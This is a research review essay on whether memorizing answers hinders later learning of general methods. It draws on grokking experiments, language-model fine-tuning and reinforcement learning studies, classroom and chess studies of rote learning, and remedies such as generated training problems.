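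Switching the table off after training cut the model's TriviaQA score to 29% of its original level, while reading comprehension scores stayed at 81–93% of theirs. The model had therefore stored much of its factual knowledge in the table. But the table also holds common phrases, and removing it suddenly disrupts a model trained to rely on it, so this test cannot cleanly separate facts from reasoning.

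The comparison ended before any reinforcement learning. The model with the table reasoned better after pretraining, but it might not gain more from reinforcement learning. Training both models with GRPO on the same problems would test that.

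## Whether memorizing first delays or prevents learning the general rule

The order claim is that what a model memorizes first makes the general rule harder to learn later. Memorizing might only delay learning the rule, or it might prevent it entirely, which is closer to what Han and colleagues suspect of pretrained language models. In the best-studied cases, small networks trained on arithmetic, the network usually learns the rule eventually, even after memorizing first.

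### Networks that memorize first and generalize later

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on arithmetic tables. One task was division modulo 97, in which numbers start again at 0 after 96. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps around to 1. The researchers gave the network each number as an arbitrary symbol and trained it on half of all possible problems.

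Power and colleagues trained a small transformer on half of all division problems in arithmetic modulo 97. Within 1,000 steps it answered nearly every training problem correctly, but it was no better than chance on the other half. Accuracy on these unseen problems hardly moved until about step 100,000 and became nearly perfect only around step 1,000,000. They called this delayed jump grokking.

Memorizing didn't stop this network from learning to divide. The length of the delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. With plenty of training problems, accuracy on seen and unseen problems rose almost together. On a task about combining permutations of five objects, when the training set contained only 25–30% of the problems, each 1% cut in training data lengthened the median time to generalize by 40–50%.

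For one formula, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network memorized its training problems but never learned the general rule, even when trained on 95% of all the problems. Memorizing could have prevented it from learning the rule, but the runs may also have been too short, since they ended after 100,000 steps, about when the division network was starting to improve. The network may also have been unable to find this rule whether or not it had memorized anything.

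### The rule inside the network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network learns. They trained one on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs. The trained network adds numbers by treating them as rotations. On a dial with 113 positions, turning 100 positions from 0 and then 50 more ends at 37, which is 100 + 50 modulo 113.

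The network in effect uses five dials that turn at different speeds. On each dial, one unit is k/113 of a full turn, where k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. To add a and b, the network gives every candidate answer c a score of roughly

Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), summed over the five values of k.

The correct answer scores 1 on every dial, for a total of 5. One dial would not separate the candidates well. An answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998 on the dial with k = 14, but it totals only about 1.4 over all five. The real network weights the dials somewhat differently. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, performance fell to chance. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a similar method for multiplication, in which the network replaces numbers with a modular version of their logarithms, so that multiplying becomes adding.

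Once Nanda and colleagues knew what the rule looked like inside the network, they could track how it developed during training. For the first 1,400 epochs, or passes through the training data, the network memorized. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, it gradually switched to using the rule on the training problems, but its accuracy on unseen problems stayed low. That accuracy jumped between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the network lost the memorized answers. The network was therefore learning the rule for most of the time it seemed only to be memorizing. But the remaining memorized answers apparently kept the rule from improving its accuracy on unseen problems for a while, which gives some support to the mild version of the claim.

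### Why the rule can displace a lookup table

Developers often add a penalty for large weights, known as weight decay. Training then minimizes

prediction loss + (α/2)‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, use this penalty to explain the jump. Even when every training answer is right, the network can reduce its prediction loss by becoming more confident, but that takes larger weights. Weight decay therefore favors whichever method produces more confidence from smaller weights. A lookup table needs more weight for every added problem, whereas a rule already covers new problems.

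Storage requirements show the same contrast. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* gives the storage needed to memorize n answers as n × log₂V bits, where V is the number of symbols in the vocabulary. Addition modulo 113 uses 113 numbers and two other symbols, so each answer takes log₂115, or about 6.85 bits. The rule needs a sine and a cosine for each of the 113 numbers on each of the five dials, or 1,130 values. If each value takes 10 bits, an invented figure, the rule takes 11,300 bits.

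| Pairs in the training set | Cost of a lookup table | Cost of the rule's values |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6,800 bits | 11,300 bits |
| 3,830 (30% of all pairs) | 26,200 bits | 11,300 bits |
| 12,769 (all pairs) | 87,400 bits | 11,300 bits |

The lookup table takes less capacity than the rule for 1,000 pairs but more for 3,830. The network also has to combine the values, but the capacity needed for that doesn't grow with the number of pairs either.

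Varma and colleagues measured efficiency by the size of the weights and found the same pattern. Networks that could only memorize, because their training answers were random, needed larger weights as the dataset grew. Networks that relied on the rule needed weights of about the same size however large the dataset was.

There should therefore be a critical dataset size below which training favors memorizing. To test this, the researchers took networks that had learned addition perfectly and continued training them on only some of the problems. When the remaining set was small enough, accuracy on the other problems fell to nearly zero, a collapse they called ungrokking. They also trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 problems, somewhat above their estimate of the critical size. At least six ended up using a mixture of memorizing and the general rule, one of them with 83% accuracy.

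Ungrokking bears on the claim about learning order because these networks learned the rule first and still ended up memorizing. The amount of data in their current training mattered more than their earlier training. The result also suggests that long training on a few repeated problems could damage a general method that a model already has.

Weight decay can't be the whole explanation. Power and colleagues' division network grokked without it, although Nanda and colleagues' networks needed either weight decay or some other restraint on the weights. Varma and colleagues accept that their account is incomplete and suspect that training without weight decay has a similar but weaker bias.

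### Whether memorizing causes the delay

When a network memorizes first and learns the general rule later, memorizing may not be the cause of the delay. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* compares how long networks of different sizes take to learn modular division with how long they take to memorize the same number of random answers. Small networks showed no delay, even when they had enough capacity to store every answer, because they learned division before they could have memorized the training problems.

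Larger networks memorized much faster. Memorizing took roughly 12 × e^(11.1f) epochs, where f is the share of the network's capacity that the answers would fill. If the answers would fill 40% of a network, it needs about 1,000 epochs, while a network four times as large needs about 37. The time to learn division also fell with size, but less steeply. The gap therefore seems to have opened because larger networks memorized sooner, not because they learned the rule more slowly.

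This counts against even the mild version of the claim, at least for this task. The evidence is indirect because the networks probably did some memorizing while they learned to divide, and the study did not test whether one process interfered with the other. Training otherwise identical networks with and without an obstacle to memorizing would be a better test.

### Signs of grokking in pretraining

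*Omnigrok* (2022) reports grokking on images, film reviews and molecular data, but the effect was weaker than in arithmetic and required a slightly unusual set-up. Language models are a harder case because pretraining covers a huge range of text and uses most of it about once.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for the effect in ten saved copies of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a training text as memorized once the model's prediction loss on it stayed low. Benchmark scores began to rise steadily only after the model had memorized many texts, and mathematics and code required more memorized texts than common sense or specialist knowledge did. Different groups of texts went through memorization and then generalization at different times, and groups memorized later tended to have a longer delay between the two. Meanwhile,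 the model began to send different texts through more similar sequences of experts, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that it was finding shared structure.

This is weaker evidence than the arithmetic results. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, a model can have a low loss on a text before training on it, so their measure of memorization partly captures general skill at prediction. They also grouped test questions by when the model began to answer them correctly and consistently. This guaranteed that each group would show a jump in accuracy, but not that the jump would come so long after the model had memorized the related training texts.

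*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) speculates that very large models trained at high learning rates would learn general rules while memorizing little, though its author considers this unlikely.

### Why grokking may not carry over to reinforcement learning

The arithmetic experiments train a network from scratch on one small task, often for thousands of passes. A language model starts reinforcement learning after pretraining on a vast amount of text, and it may already have memorized solutions to the training problems. Grokking in the arithmetic experiments does not show that a language model would eventually replace those solutions with a general method.

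Reinforcement learning may also lack the pressure that favors a general rule. In the arithmetic experiments, the prediction loss keeps falling as the model becomes more confident, even after every answer is right, so training can still shift the model toward a more efficient method. GRPO gets no such signal from a problem that the model solves by recall every time. Leaked solutions also take up almost none of a model's capacity, so removing them would barely reduce the weight decay penalty.

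### Cases where memorizing is necessary

Modular addition is unusual because one rule covers every case. Many facts follow no rule, and memorizing them is not a failure to generalize. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (Wu, Das and colleagues, 2025) cites Vitaly Feldman's 2020 argument that a model trained on long-tailed data may have to memorize rare examples to reach the best possible accuracy. In such data, many kinds of case are individually rare but common together.

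Suppose that half of all cases belong to 50,000 rare types, each making up one case in 100,000, and that a model trains on 100,000 cases. About 37% of the rare types will appear exactly once. A model that ignored one-off examples would learn nothing about these types, which make up about 18% of new cases. The model has no way to separate in advance the one-off examples that are errors from those that represent a rare type, so it does better on average by memorizing them all.

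Feldman's argument is a good reason for a language model to memorize the birthplace of a minor historical figure, but a much weaker reason to memorize the answer to a competition problem, because learning a method would let the model solve that problem and others like it. The argument also doesn't establish whether memorized facts make a rule harder to learn.

### Logic puzzles where both rise together

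Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, tested language models on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. For example, if Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that they are both knights, then Bob must be lying and Ann is the knight. A program generated the puzzles and could change one statement in a puzzle to give it a different answer at about the same difficulty.

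They scored memorization as

(puzzles solved − puzzles solved both before and after the change) / all puzzles.

They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini on separate sets of puzzles with two to eight people. The memorization score reached about 50% on the eight-person training puzzles. Accuracy on new puzzles also rose, and training on one size of puzzle generally helped with the others. As Llama's memorization score rose, it became less likely to fail a changed version of a training puzzle it had solved.

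These two trends are compatible. Suppose a model first solves 40 of 100 puzzles, and still solves 10 of those 40 after they are changed. Later it solves 90, and still solves 50 of those after they are changed. The memorization score rises from 30% (30 of 100) to 40% (40 of 100), while the share of solved puzzles that the model fails after a change drops from 75% (30 of 40) to 44% (40 of 90). The score can therefore rise simply because the model solves more puzzles, including by reasoning.

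The models could also learn from answers alone. After fine-tuning on 10,000 eight-person puzzles and their answers, with no reasoning steps, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new ones, up from almost none. Random guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time. Llama 3 8B improved on new puzzles even when every training answer was wrong, perhaps because each answer still identified some of the people correctly. GPT-4o-mini improved when up to half of the training answers were wrong, but not when all of them were.

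This is good evidence that memorizing training puzzles does not prevent a model from learning to solve new ones. It doesn't show that memorizing helps, because memorization and the ability to solve new puzzles could both increase with more training. A comparison model trained for the same number of steps, but shown each puzzle only once, would separate the effect of memorizing from the effect of more training.

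One result does fit the claim that what a model learns first can interfere with a later rule. When Xie and colleagues changed the rules so that knights always lie, accuracy fell almost to zero. They suspect that the models ignored the new definition in the prompt because they associate knights with honesty. That association could come from pretraining or from the fine-tuning puzzles, in which knights always told the truth.

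### Giving meaning to memorized facts

Wu, Das and colleagues tested whether a model can use facts it first learned by rote. They had Qwen2.5-1.5B memorize invented pairs of names joined only by a meaningless symbol. They then taught the model what the symbol meant by fine-tuning it on ordinary questions about some of the pairs, such as who someone's mother is. The table shows results for 100 invented facts about authors, where fine-tuning used 50 of the facts and one question wording.

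| Epochs of rote learning | Recall with the symbol | Accuracy on new question wordings after one epoch of teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 35% |
| 6 | 100% | 89% |
| 10 | 100% | 98% |
| 20 | 100% | 98% |

Further rote learning made the facts easier to use even after recall was perfect. A single fact was enough to teach the meaning, although this took eight epochs and accuracy reached only about 75%. With one question wording and the same number of training tokens, starting with rote learning led to much higher accuracy than fine-tuning on ordinary questions from the start.

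That comparison is one of the few that changes the order of training while keeping the amount constant, and its result contradicts the claim that memorizing first delays or prevents learning the general rule. But it tested answering differently worded questions about memorized facts, which requires little reasoning. Combining facts was harder. When the model had to link someone's mother to the mother's university, accuracy was 14% after 0 to 15 epochs of rote learning and 36% after 20. On a multiple-choice version, going from 15 to 20 epochs didn't improve accuracy. The models with more rote learning also had more training in total, so the improvement may not be due to the order.

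Repetition can also help models learn mathematical rules. *Emergent properties with repeated examples* (2024), by François Charton and Julia Kempe, studies greatest common divisors, multiplication modulo 67 and matrix eigenvalues. For the same number of training steps, models that saw a smaller set of examples repeatedly did better than models that saw a larger set only once. So repeating examples, which encourages memorizing, doesn't necessarily slow learning a rule.

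### When more fine-tuning makes a worse starting point

The evidence is less favorable when reinforcement learning comes afterwards. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang et al., 2025) challenges the common assumption that the model with the best score after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) will also be best after RLVR. Some of its comparisons used examples from the same source but varied the number of different examples, the learning rate and the number of epochs. Others kept the training method the same and changed the dataset.

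As Qu summarizes the results, models that scored higher after SFT could end up weaker than lower-scoring ones after identical reinforcement learning. Pass@k at a large k and prediction loss on examples left out of the fine-tuning were better predictors of the outcome. Both can reveal that a model has become accurate on a narrow range of solutions but worse at producing others, which would leave reinforcement learning with fewer kinds of solutions to reinforce. Cheng and colleagues' models trained only on combined questions may be an example.

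These results support the limited claim that heavy fine-tuning on particular solutions hinders later learning from rewards. They don't show that facts memorized in pretraining have the same effect. A fine-tuned model can also produce less varied answers without having memorized individual ones.

Training on bare answers may do more harm when the model already has a working method. In Han and colleagues' vector experiment, Qwen had a method that usually worked, and the training displaced it. GPT-4o-mini could solve almost none of the eight-person logic puzzles at first, so there was little for the training to displace. The tasks and models differ too much for this to be more than a plausible explanation.

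### A sudden jump under reinforcement learning

*RL Grokking Recipe* also reports what its researchers call grokking during reinforcement learning. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots that carry strips of colored tape, into a small programming language that no model could have seen in pretraining. A typical task was to accept only tapes containing the sequence green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test problems, with 128 attempts at each.

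GRPO made no progress when only programs that passed every test case earned a reward, because every attempt earned zero. The researchers then rewarded the share of test cases that a program passed. This partial reward rose for about 100 steps and leveled off, with almost no fully correct programs. They then switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct. Then the rate rose abruptly, and the model eventually solved nearly every test problem.

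Very few successes may have been enough to start the rise. Each step used 48 problems with 16 attempts at each, or 768 programs. Even at a success rate of 0.01%, 450 steps would produce about 35 correct programs for the reward to strengthen.

The jump differs from grokking in the arithmetic networks because the model had not memorized the training problems and was failing them too until it found a method. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether memorizing delays learning a rule. It does show that a model with extensive pretrained knowledge can learn an unfamiliar method from rewards, if partial credit first brings it close enough to succeed occasionally.

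The model's earlier practice also mattered. After the same basic exercises, some copies trained on recognizing patterns in the tape and others on comparing numbers, with the colors read as binary digits. The two sets of tasks were about equally hard, but only the pattern tasks prepared the model to find color sequences. The number tasks may have done no harm, since a model without suitable preparation also failed. On a harder group of Manufactoria problems, the model never wrote a fully correct program, even with partial credit.

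## What studies of rote and conceptual learning in people show

Long before language models existed, teachers worried about a version of the order claim, that pupils who learned to get answers by rote would later find it harder to understand why the method worked. Researchers have since tested related ideas on schoolchildren, undergraduates and chess masters, and the results depend heavily on what people had memorized. Memorizing a fact, such as 6 × 8 = 48, seems to do little harm and often helps. Most of the harm comes from memorizing procedures without understanding them, and only under some conditions.

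### Formulas before meaning

*Interference of instrumental instruction in subsequent relational learning* (Pesek and Kirshner, 2000) compared two ways of teaching fifth-graders about area and perimeter. One group spent five days memorizing and practicing formulas, then three days on lessons about what area and perimeter mean. The other group had only the three days of conceptual lessons, and it did better afterwards. Interviews suggested that the earlier drill had affected how pupils thought about the problems and monitored their own understanding, as well as their attitude to the later lessons.

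The group that did worse had more than twice as much teaching, so a shortage of lessons can't explain the result. The size of the harm is less certain. ASCD's *Teach Mathematics Right the First Time*, an article for teachers, quotes Pesek and Kirshner's conclusion that these pupils gained "no more, and most probably less, conceptual understanding" than the others. The study also had no group that learned the formulas after the conceptual lessons, so it can't show that drill does harm only when it comes first.

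Schwartz, Chase and colleagues (2011) varied the order of instruction more cleanly in *Practicing Versus Inventing With Contrasting Cases*. They taught 128 adolescents about density and other physical quantities that are ratios. Some students heard the formula and then practiced it on a set of examples. Others tried to invent a formula for the same examples before hearing the standard one. Both groups used the formulas equally well in word problems, but the students who had tried to invent them understood the ratios better and more often applied the idea to an unrelated topic, the stiffness of springs.

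Sinha and Kapur's (2021) meta-analysis, *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works*, combined 53 studies of this kind. On average, students who tried problems before instruction scored 0.36 standard deviations higher than those who had instruction first, which puts the average problems-first student above about 64% of the other group. For pupils in grades two to five, however, the results favored instruction first. Pesek and Kirshner's fifth-graders fall in that range, so their result is not simply another example of the overall effect.

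These experiments on inventing and problem solving are also only indirect evidence about memorization, because a student who hears an explanation first may fully understand it. The explanation may still do some harm by removing the need to look for the problem's structure, much as a recalled answer removes the need to reason.

### Practiced arithmetic and the equals sign

American children mostly learn arithmetic from problems with the operation on the left and the answer on the right. Many come to treat the equals sign as an instruction to add up all the numbers. Given 1 + 2 + 3 = 4 + __, they write 10 instead of 2.

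McNeil and Alibali argued in *Why Won't You Change Your Mind?* (2005) that this habit hinders later learning. Among the schoolchildren they tested, those who relied on it most learned least from a lesson on such equations. This is only a correlation, and weaker pupils might both keep the habit and learn less. They also tested undergraduates, who normally understand the equals sign. The habit had apparently survived years of algebra, because some undergraduates made the children's mistake when each equation appeared for only a second and a half, particularly if an earlier task had brought the habit to mind.

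In two studies of American pupils, performance on these equations fell between the ages of seven and nine and then rose between nine and eleven, according to the University of Notre Dame's *A mathematical problem that just doesn’t add up*. If arithmetic practice caused the fall, the harm was at least partly temporary. *Activation of Operational Thinking During Arithmetic Practice Hinders Learning And Transfer* (Chesney and McNeil, 2014) reports that students who attended elementary school in Asian countries rarely make the mistake, even after a task meant to prompt it. Asian schools also teach arithmetic facts, so the facts themselves are probably not the problem.

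Chesney and McNeil tested this by keeping the kind of fact the same and changing how students practiced it. They had 62 undergraduates learn unfamiliar multiplication tables, such as the 18 times table, through 690 practice problems over four sessions. In most of its problems, one group saw words such as "makes" or "multiplies to" in place of the equals sign. Another group saw phrases such as "is equivalent to", and a third saw the ordinary sign. The first group gained less fluency, both with the facts they had practiced and with problems that used them in a new way.

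One of the algebra problems was 18(z + 2) = 54. Knowing that 18 × 3 is 54 helps only if a student can also go from 54 back to 18 × 3. Practice that presents the fact as a one-way command may not teach students to do this. Each group had only about 20 students, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the experiment is still useful because all three groups were memorizing multiplication facts.

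Time pressure may have a similar effect. Jazbutis, Wiseheart and colleagues (2023) found that people forgot practiced arithmetic facts at similar rates whether or not they had practiced under time pressure. Those who had practiced without it also gradually improved on related facts they had never practiced, possibly because a person with enough time can work out an unknown answer from a related fact.

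In the University of Notre Dame's *ND research arithmetic knowledge hinders algebraic problem solving in undergrads*, McNeil says "it would be silly to condemn arithmetic practice outright" and recommends more varied problems, such as __ = 3 + 4 alongside 3 + 4 = __.

### Familiar solutions that hide better ones

A habit of this kind can form in minutes. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out a set amount of water using three jars. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, for example, they could get 100 by filling the largest jar, then pouring off 21 once and 3 twice. After five problems that were solved the same way, people got one that also had a shorter solution. Jars of 23, 49 and 3 give 20 by the old method (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but also by 23 − 3.

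*Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) summarizes results showing that more than 80% of people who did a set of practice problems then missed a shorter method. On a later problem that only the shorter method could solve, 64% of the people who had practiced failed, compared with 5% of those who had skipped the practice problems. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set.

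Luchins reported that practice beyond the first problem made no difference. *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task* (Crooks and McNeil, 2009) tested that claim by giving 81 undergraduates between 0 and 40 practice problems.

| Practice problems | Used the short method on both problems that allowed either | Solved the problem that required the short method |
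|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 22% | 89% |
| 5 | 27% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 75% |
| 40 | 7% | 43% |

A single practice problem was enough to make most students overlook the short method on problems where both methods worked, which is close to what Luchins reported. It took much more practice before students failed problems that only the short method could solve. Everyone who had solved five or ten practice problems still found the short method on those, so the experiment did not reproduce the high failure rate Luchins reported after five.

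Each group had about 14 students, and those who solved 40 practice problems may also have been tired or bored. Crooks and McNeil did not include a group that solved 40 varied problems, which would have separated the effects of tiredness from those of habit.

The effect was almost invisible in the students' answers. Of the 81 students, 79 solved both of the problems that allowed either method, but only 24 used the short method on both. Marking only the answers would not have shown which method a student used, and neither would an outcome reward, which also depends only on the final answer.

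Bilalić and colleagues found the same effect in experts. They showed chess players a position with a famous five-move checkmate, which young players commonly learn, and a less familiar one that takes three moves. They asked for the shortest win and set no time limit. All six grandmasters found the three-move solution, but only half of the six international masters did, along with two of 11 masters and none of 11 candidate masters, the next rank down. When the researchers moved one bishop so that the famous solution no longer worked, everyone who had missed the shorter solution found it.

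The candidate masters' stored knowledge therefore both helped and hindered them. When the bishop was moved, they all found a solution that average club players never found in the same position. But they did no better than those players when the famous solution was available.

Other experts greatly underestimated the effect. Bilalić and colleagues showed both solutions to 12 of them, who predicted that 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter one.

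The players who failed said they had looked for a better solution. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, a later review by the same researchers, describes an experiment that tracked the eye movements of another group of candidate masters. These players believed they were searching for alternatives, but they kept looking at the squares involved in the solution they already had. Their first idea seems to have directed their attention to whatever supported it.

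The grandmasters' success suggests that more knowledge can protect against the effect, though there were only six of them and they may differ from weaker players in other ways. All six noticed the famous solution first, then found the better one in a median of seven seconds. Bilalić and colleagues think the grandmasters also knew the better solution's three-move pattern well enough for it to come to mind quickly. On this account, the weaker players struggled because they knew one solution much better than the other.

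Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The mechanisms and boundary conditions of the Einstellung effect in chess*, also tracked players' eye movements. When the familiar move was good but not the best, players who chose it kept looking at it. When the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it. Apparently, people can abandon a memorized solution if they can see that it fails, but are more likely to stick with one that works well enough.

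Some evidence that experience makes people inflexible has not been replicated. In 1995 Hecht and Proffitt reported that waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water's surface in a tilted container. A 1997 study found the opposite. Tenney and colleagues (2026) repeated the original experiment with 407 adults in Germany and found only a small difference that could easily have been due to chance. This weakens the broad claim that practical experience hinders judgment, but it barely affects the water-jar and chess results, because in those experiments the researchers controlled whether a familiar solution was available.

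### Knowledge that helps people understand

Studies have found more benefit from knowing facts than from knowing fixed procedures. In *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text*, Recht and Leslie (1988) had 64 junior-high-school students read an account of half an inning of baseball, then act it out with a model field, retell it and summarize it. Half were good readers and half poor, and half of each group knew a lot about baseball. Poor readers who knew the game did better than good readers who didn't, and reading ability made little difference.

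The students who knew baseball had learned about it before the study, so they may also have been more interested in the text. The test was also about baseball, and the same knowledge can mislead people on other tasks. Bilalić and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Jennifer Wiley, who gave people puzzles that ask for one word linking three others. The answer to "plate", "broken" and "shot" is "glass", but "plate" may make a baseball fan think of "home". People who knew more about baseball did worse on these misleading puzzles.

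Recalling material can improve understanding. In *Retrieval Practice Produces More Learning than Elaborative Studying with Concept Mapping* (Karpicke and Blunt, 2011), 80 undergraduates studied a short science text in one of four ways. One group wrote down everything they could remember, reread the text and tried again. Another drew diagrams of how the ideas were connected, with the text in front of them. A week later, the recall group scored about 50% higher than the diagram group, and did better on both factual and inference questions. In a second experiment, students who practiced recall did better even when the final test was to draw a diagram. But they were recalling a connected explanation, which is very different from memorizing a formula without its meaning.

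In *Retrieval Practice & Bloom's Taxonomy*, Agarwal (2019) tested whether quizzing students on facts helps them with harder questions, which ask them to apply or evaluate what they have learned. In two experiments with college students and one in a middle school, fact quizzes improved later scores on facts but not on the harder questions. Quizzes with harder questions did improve those scores. This counts against the idea that learners must first memorize the facts and will then reason better. However, students in every condition had studied the material and already knew some of the facts, so the results don't show that knowing facts is useless.

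Procedures can also support understanding. *Developing Conceptual Understanding and Procedural Skill in Mathematics* (Rittle-Johnson, Siegler and Alibali, 2001) studied fifth- and sixth-graders learning to place decimals on a number line. Children who began with a better grasp of the concept improved more at the procedure, and those who improved more at the procedure gained more understanding. The second finding is a correlation, so a third factor, such as general ability, could explain part of it.

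An earlier experiment by Rittle-Johnson and Alibali (1999) assigned children to different lessons on the equals-sign problems. Many of the children who were taught the principle worked out a correct procedure themselves and used it on new kinds of problem. Teaching children the procedure also improved their understanding, but they were less able to apply what they had learned to new kinds of problem. Learning a procedure first therefore did not block understanding in this experiment, although starting with the principle worked better.

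*What the Science of Learning Teaches Us About Arithmetic Fluency* (McNeil, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on how children learn arithmetic. It recommends teaching concepts and strategies explicitly, then having children practice recalling facts, with time limits only once their answers are accurate. It also recommends giving children time to discuss and explain their methods. A summary from the Association for Psychological Science, *Science Explains How Children Best Learn Math*, adds that fluent pupils are better prepared for algebra and word problems, and that fluency is associated with later education and income, though these associations don't prove that memorizing facts caused the later success. McNeil and her coauthors recommend memorizing facts even though she did much of the research on how arithmetic practice interferes with equations.

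### What separates help from harm

The studies differ in what people learned and in whether that learning alone could get them through the test.

| Study | What people had learned | What the test required | Effect of that learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pesek and Kirshner | Formulas, before their meaning | Understanding area and perimeter | None or harmful |
| McNeil and Alibali | A habit suited to one format | Equations in another format | Harmful |
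| Crooks and McNeil | One method, repeated | A different method | Harmful after 20 or more problems |
| Bilalić and colleagues | A famous solution | A shorter solution | Harmful, except for grandmasters |
| Recht and Leslie | Facts about baseball | Following a baseball story | Helpful |
| Karpicke and Blunt | An explanatory text | Facts and inferences from that text | Helpful |
| Agarwal | Separate facts from a text | Applying and evaluating ideas | No clear benefit |

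Prior learning hurt people's performance when they had learned a complete method for producing an answer and the test called for a different method. It helped when what they knew was only part of what they needed and they still had to work with it to reach an answer. Cheng and colleagues' language models showed a similar difference between memorized solution patterns and single facts.

This distinction doesn't explain why Rittle-Johnson and colleagues' pupils apparently understood more because they had learned a procedure. It may matter that placing 0.509 on a number line forces a child to think about what each digit is worth, whereas a child can multiply length by width to find an area without thinking about what area is. A procedure probably does the most harm when people can use it to get correct answers without thinking about what it means.

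The evidence that order matters is weaker. The clearest comparisons of order, by Schwartz and colleagues and in Sinha and Kapur's meta-analysis, concern explanations rather than memorized answers, and the advantage of one order over the other reversed for younger children. None of these studies tests the claim that memories take up capacity that reasoning could use.

### How far the comparison extends to language models

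Some of the conditions under which rote knowledge harms people's reasoning also apply to language models. Familiar wording can trigger a learned routine in both, as it did when the Qwen model in Shao and colleagues' study wrote Python. Both can also keep using a mediocre method because it works. A chess player who has found a checkmate has little reason to doubt it, and a model trained with an outcome reward receives the same reward for a recalled solution as for a derived one.

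The habit may persist differently in models. The candidate masters stopped searching after a few seconds because they had looked in the wrong places. GRPO samples many answers to each problem, so a less familiar method can still appear in some of them and earn a reward, but this helps mainly when the familiar method sometimes fails.

Language models also learn from far more text than pupils do, and the text is more varied. American pupils pick up the equals-sign habit from a narrow range of problems in one format. A model's pretraining text contains equations in many formats, along with explanations, proofs and corrections of common mistakes. The pupils' worksheets are more like narrow fine-tuning, such as Chu and colleagues' training on card games with a single rule. The human evidence on interference is therefore more relevant to fine-tuning on a single kind of answer than to pretraining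 as a whole.

None of these studies closely matches the case of leaked benchmark solutions. A better comparison would be a student who has memorized the answers to some practice problems and then has to learn from those same problems.

People also forget far more than language models do. They remember mathematics better when they spread practice over several sessions, and Murray, Horner and Göbel (2025), in *A Meta-analytic Review of the Effectiveness of Spacing and Retrieval Practice*, found a small to medium benefit. Karpathy thinks that poor memory pushes people toward general patterns, but none of these experiments tests that. Forgetting is selective, and McNeil and Alibali's undergraduates still had a habit from elementary school that no longer helped them. Language models lose some rare facts too, as Pouransari and colleagues found, but they can recite far more text than any person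 could.

Memorized facts help people largely because working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once, is limited. A pupil who knows 6 × 8 does not have to stop and work it out in the middle of a longer calculation. A language model should benefit less in this way because it can write down its intermediate results and refer back to all of them. However, it has only a fixed number of layers in which to compute each token, and Cheng, Tian and colleagues' lookup table seems to have helped reasoning partly by freeing some of them. Stored facts may therefore also reduce the computation a model needs.

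## Remedies and their measured effects

Most proposed remedies try to make recall less rewarding during reinforcement learning. Others change what a model learns beforehand or where it stores facts. Researchers have mostly tested these remedies without knowing which answers the models had memorized, so they can conclude from a higher score that training improved, but not that recall had been holding the model back.

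### Skipping problems the model already solves

The simplest response to the practice claim is to skip any problem on which every sampled answer is correct, as the *DAPO* system does. The model then has to generate extra answers to fill the batch.

A filter that removes a problem only when all 16 sampled answers are correct will miss many problems that the model answers from memory. If a model recalls the right answer on 90% of attempts, the filter will remove the problem only about 19% of the time. The rest of the time, the problem stays in the batch, and the reward can strengthen recall.

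Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing problems that the model usually fails but solves at least once in many attempts, and updating the selection as the model improves. But a problem would also qualify if the model recalled its leaked answer once in 50 attempts. Developers could first screen out leaked problems with Wu and colleagues' completion test, although it can miss answers that leaked with different wording.

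### Generating new problems

A program that generates problems at random largely avoids leaks, because most of the exact problems will not have appeared in pretraining text. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) released more than 100 such generators with answer checkers, covering subjects such as algebra, geometry, logic and games. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) built 400 and measured whether training on them helped with ordinary problems.

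A program can sometimes check an answer without solving the problem itself. To test integration, for example, it can pick a function, differentiate it and ask the model to recover the original. Each generator starts with its easiest problems and moves up a level whenever the model gets at least 90% right at the current top level. When Zeng and colleagues instead kept the problems easy, Qwen2.5-7B soon solved them all and stopped improving. If the practice claim is right, recalled answers should cause the same loss of signal, although this model had learned to solve the problems.

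They also trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 types of problem and tested them on 50 other types. Every model did better when trained on more types. A single generator can produce unlimited problems, so variety mattered more than quantity.

One test of transfer used ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model that had nearly stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. Training it on 400 puzzle generators for about 1,100 GPU-hours raised its average score on six mathematics, programming and logic benchmarks by 3.37 points. Training it on its original problems instead for another 3,600 GPU-hours added only 0.49 points. This is good evidence that generated puzzles can improve performance on ordinary problems. But the model had little left to learn from its original problems, so new problems of any kind might have helped.

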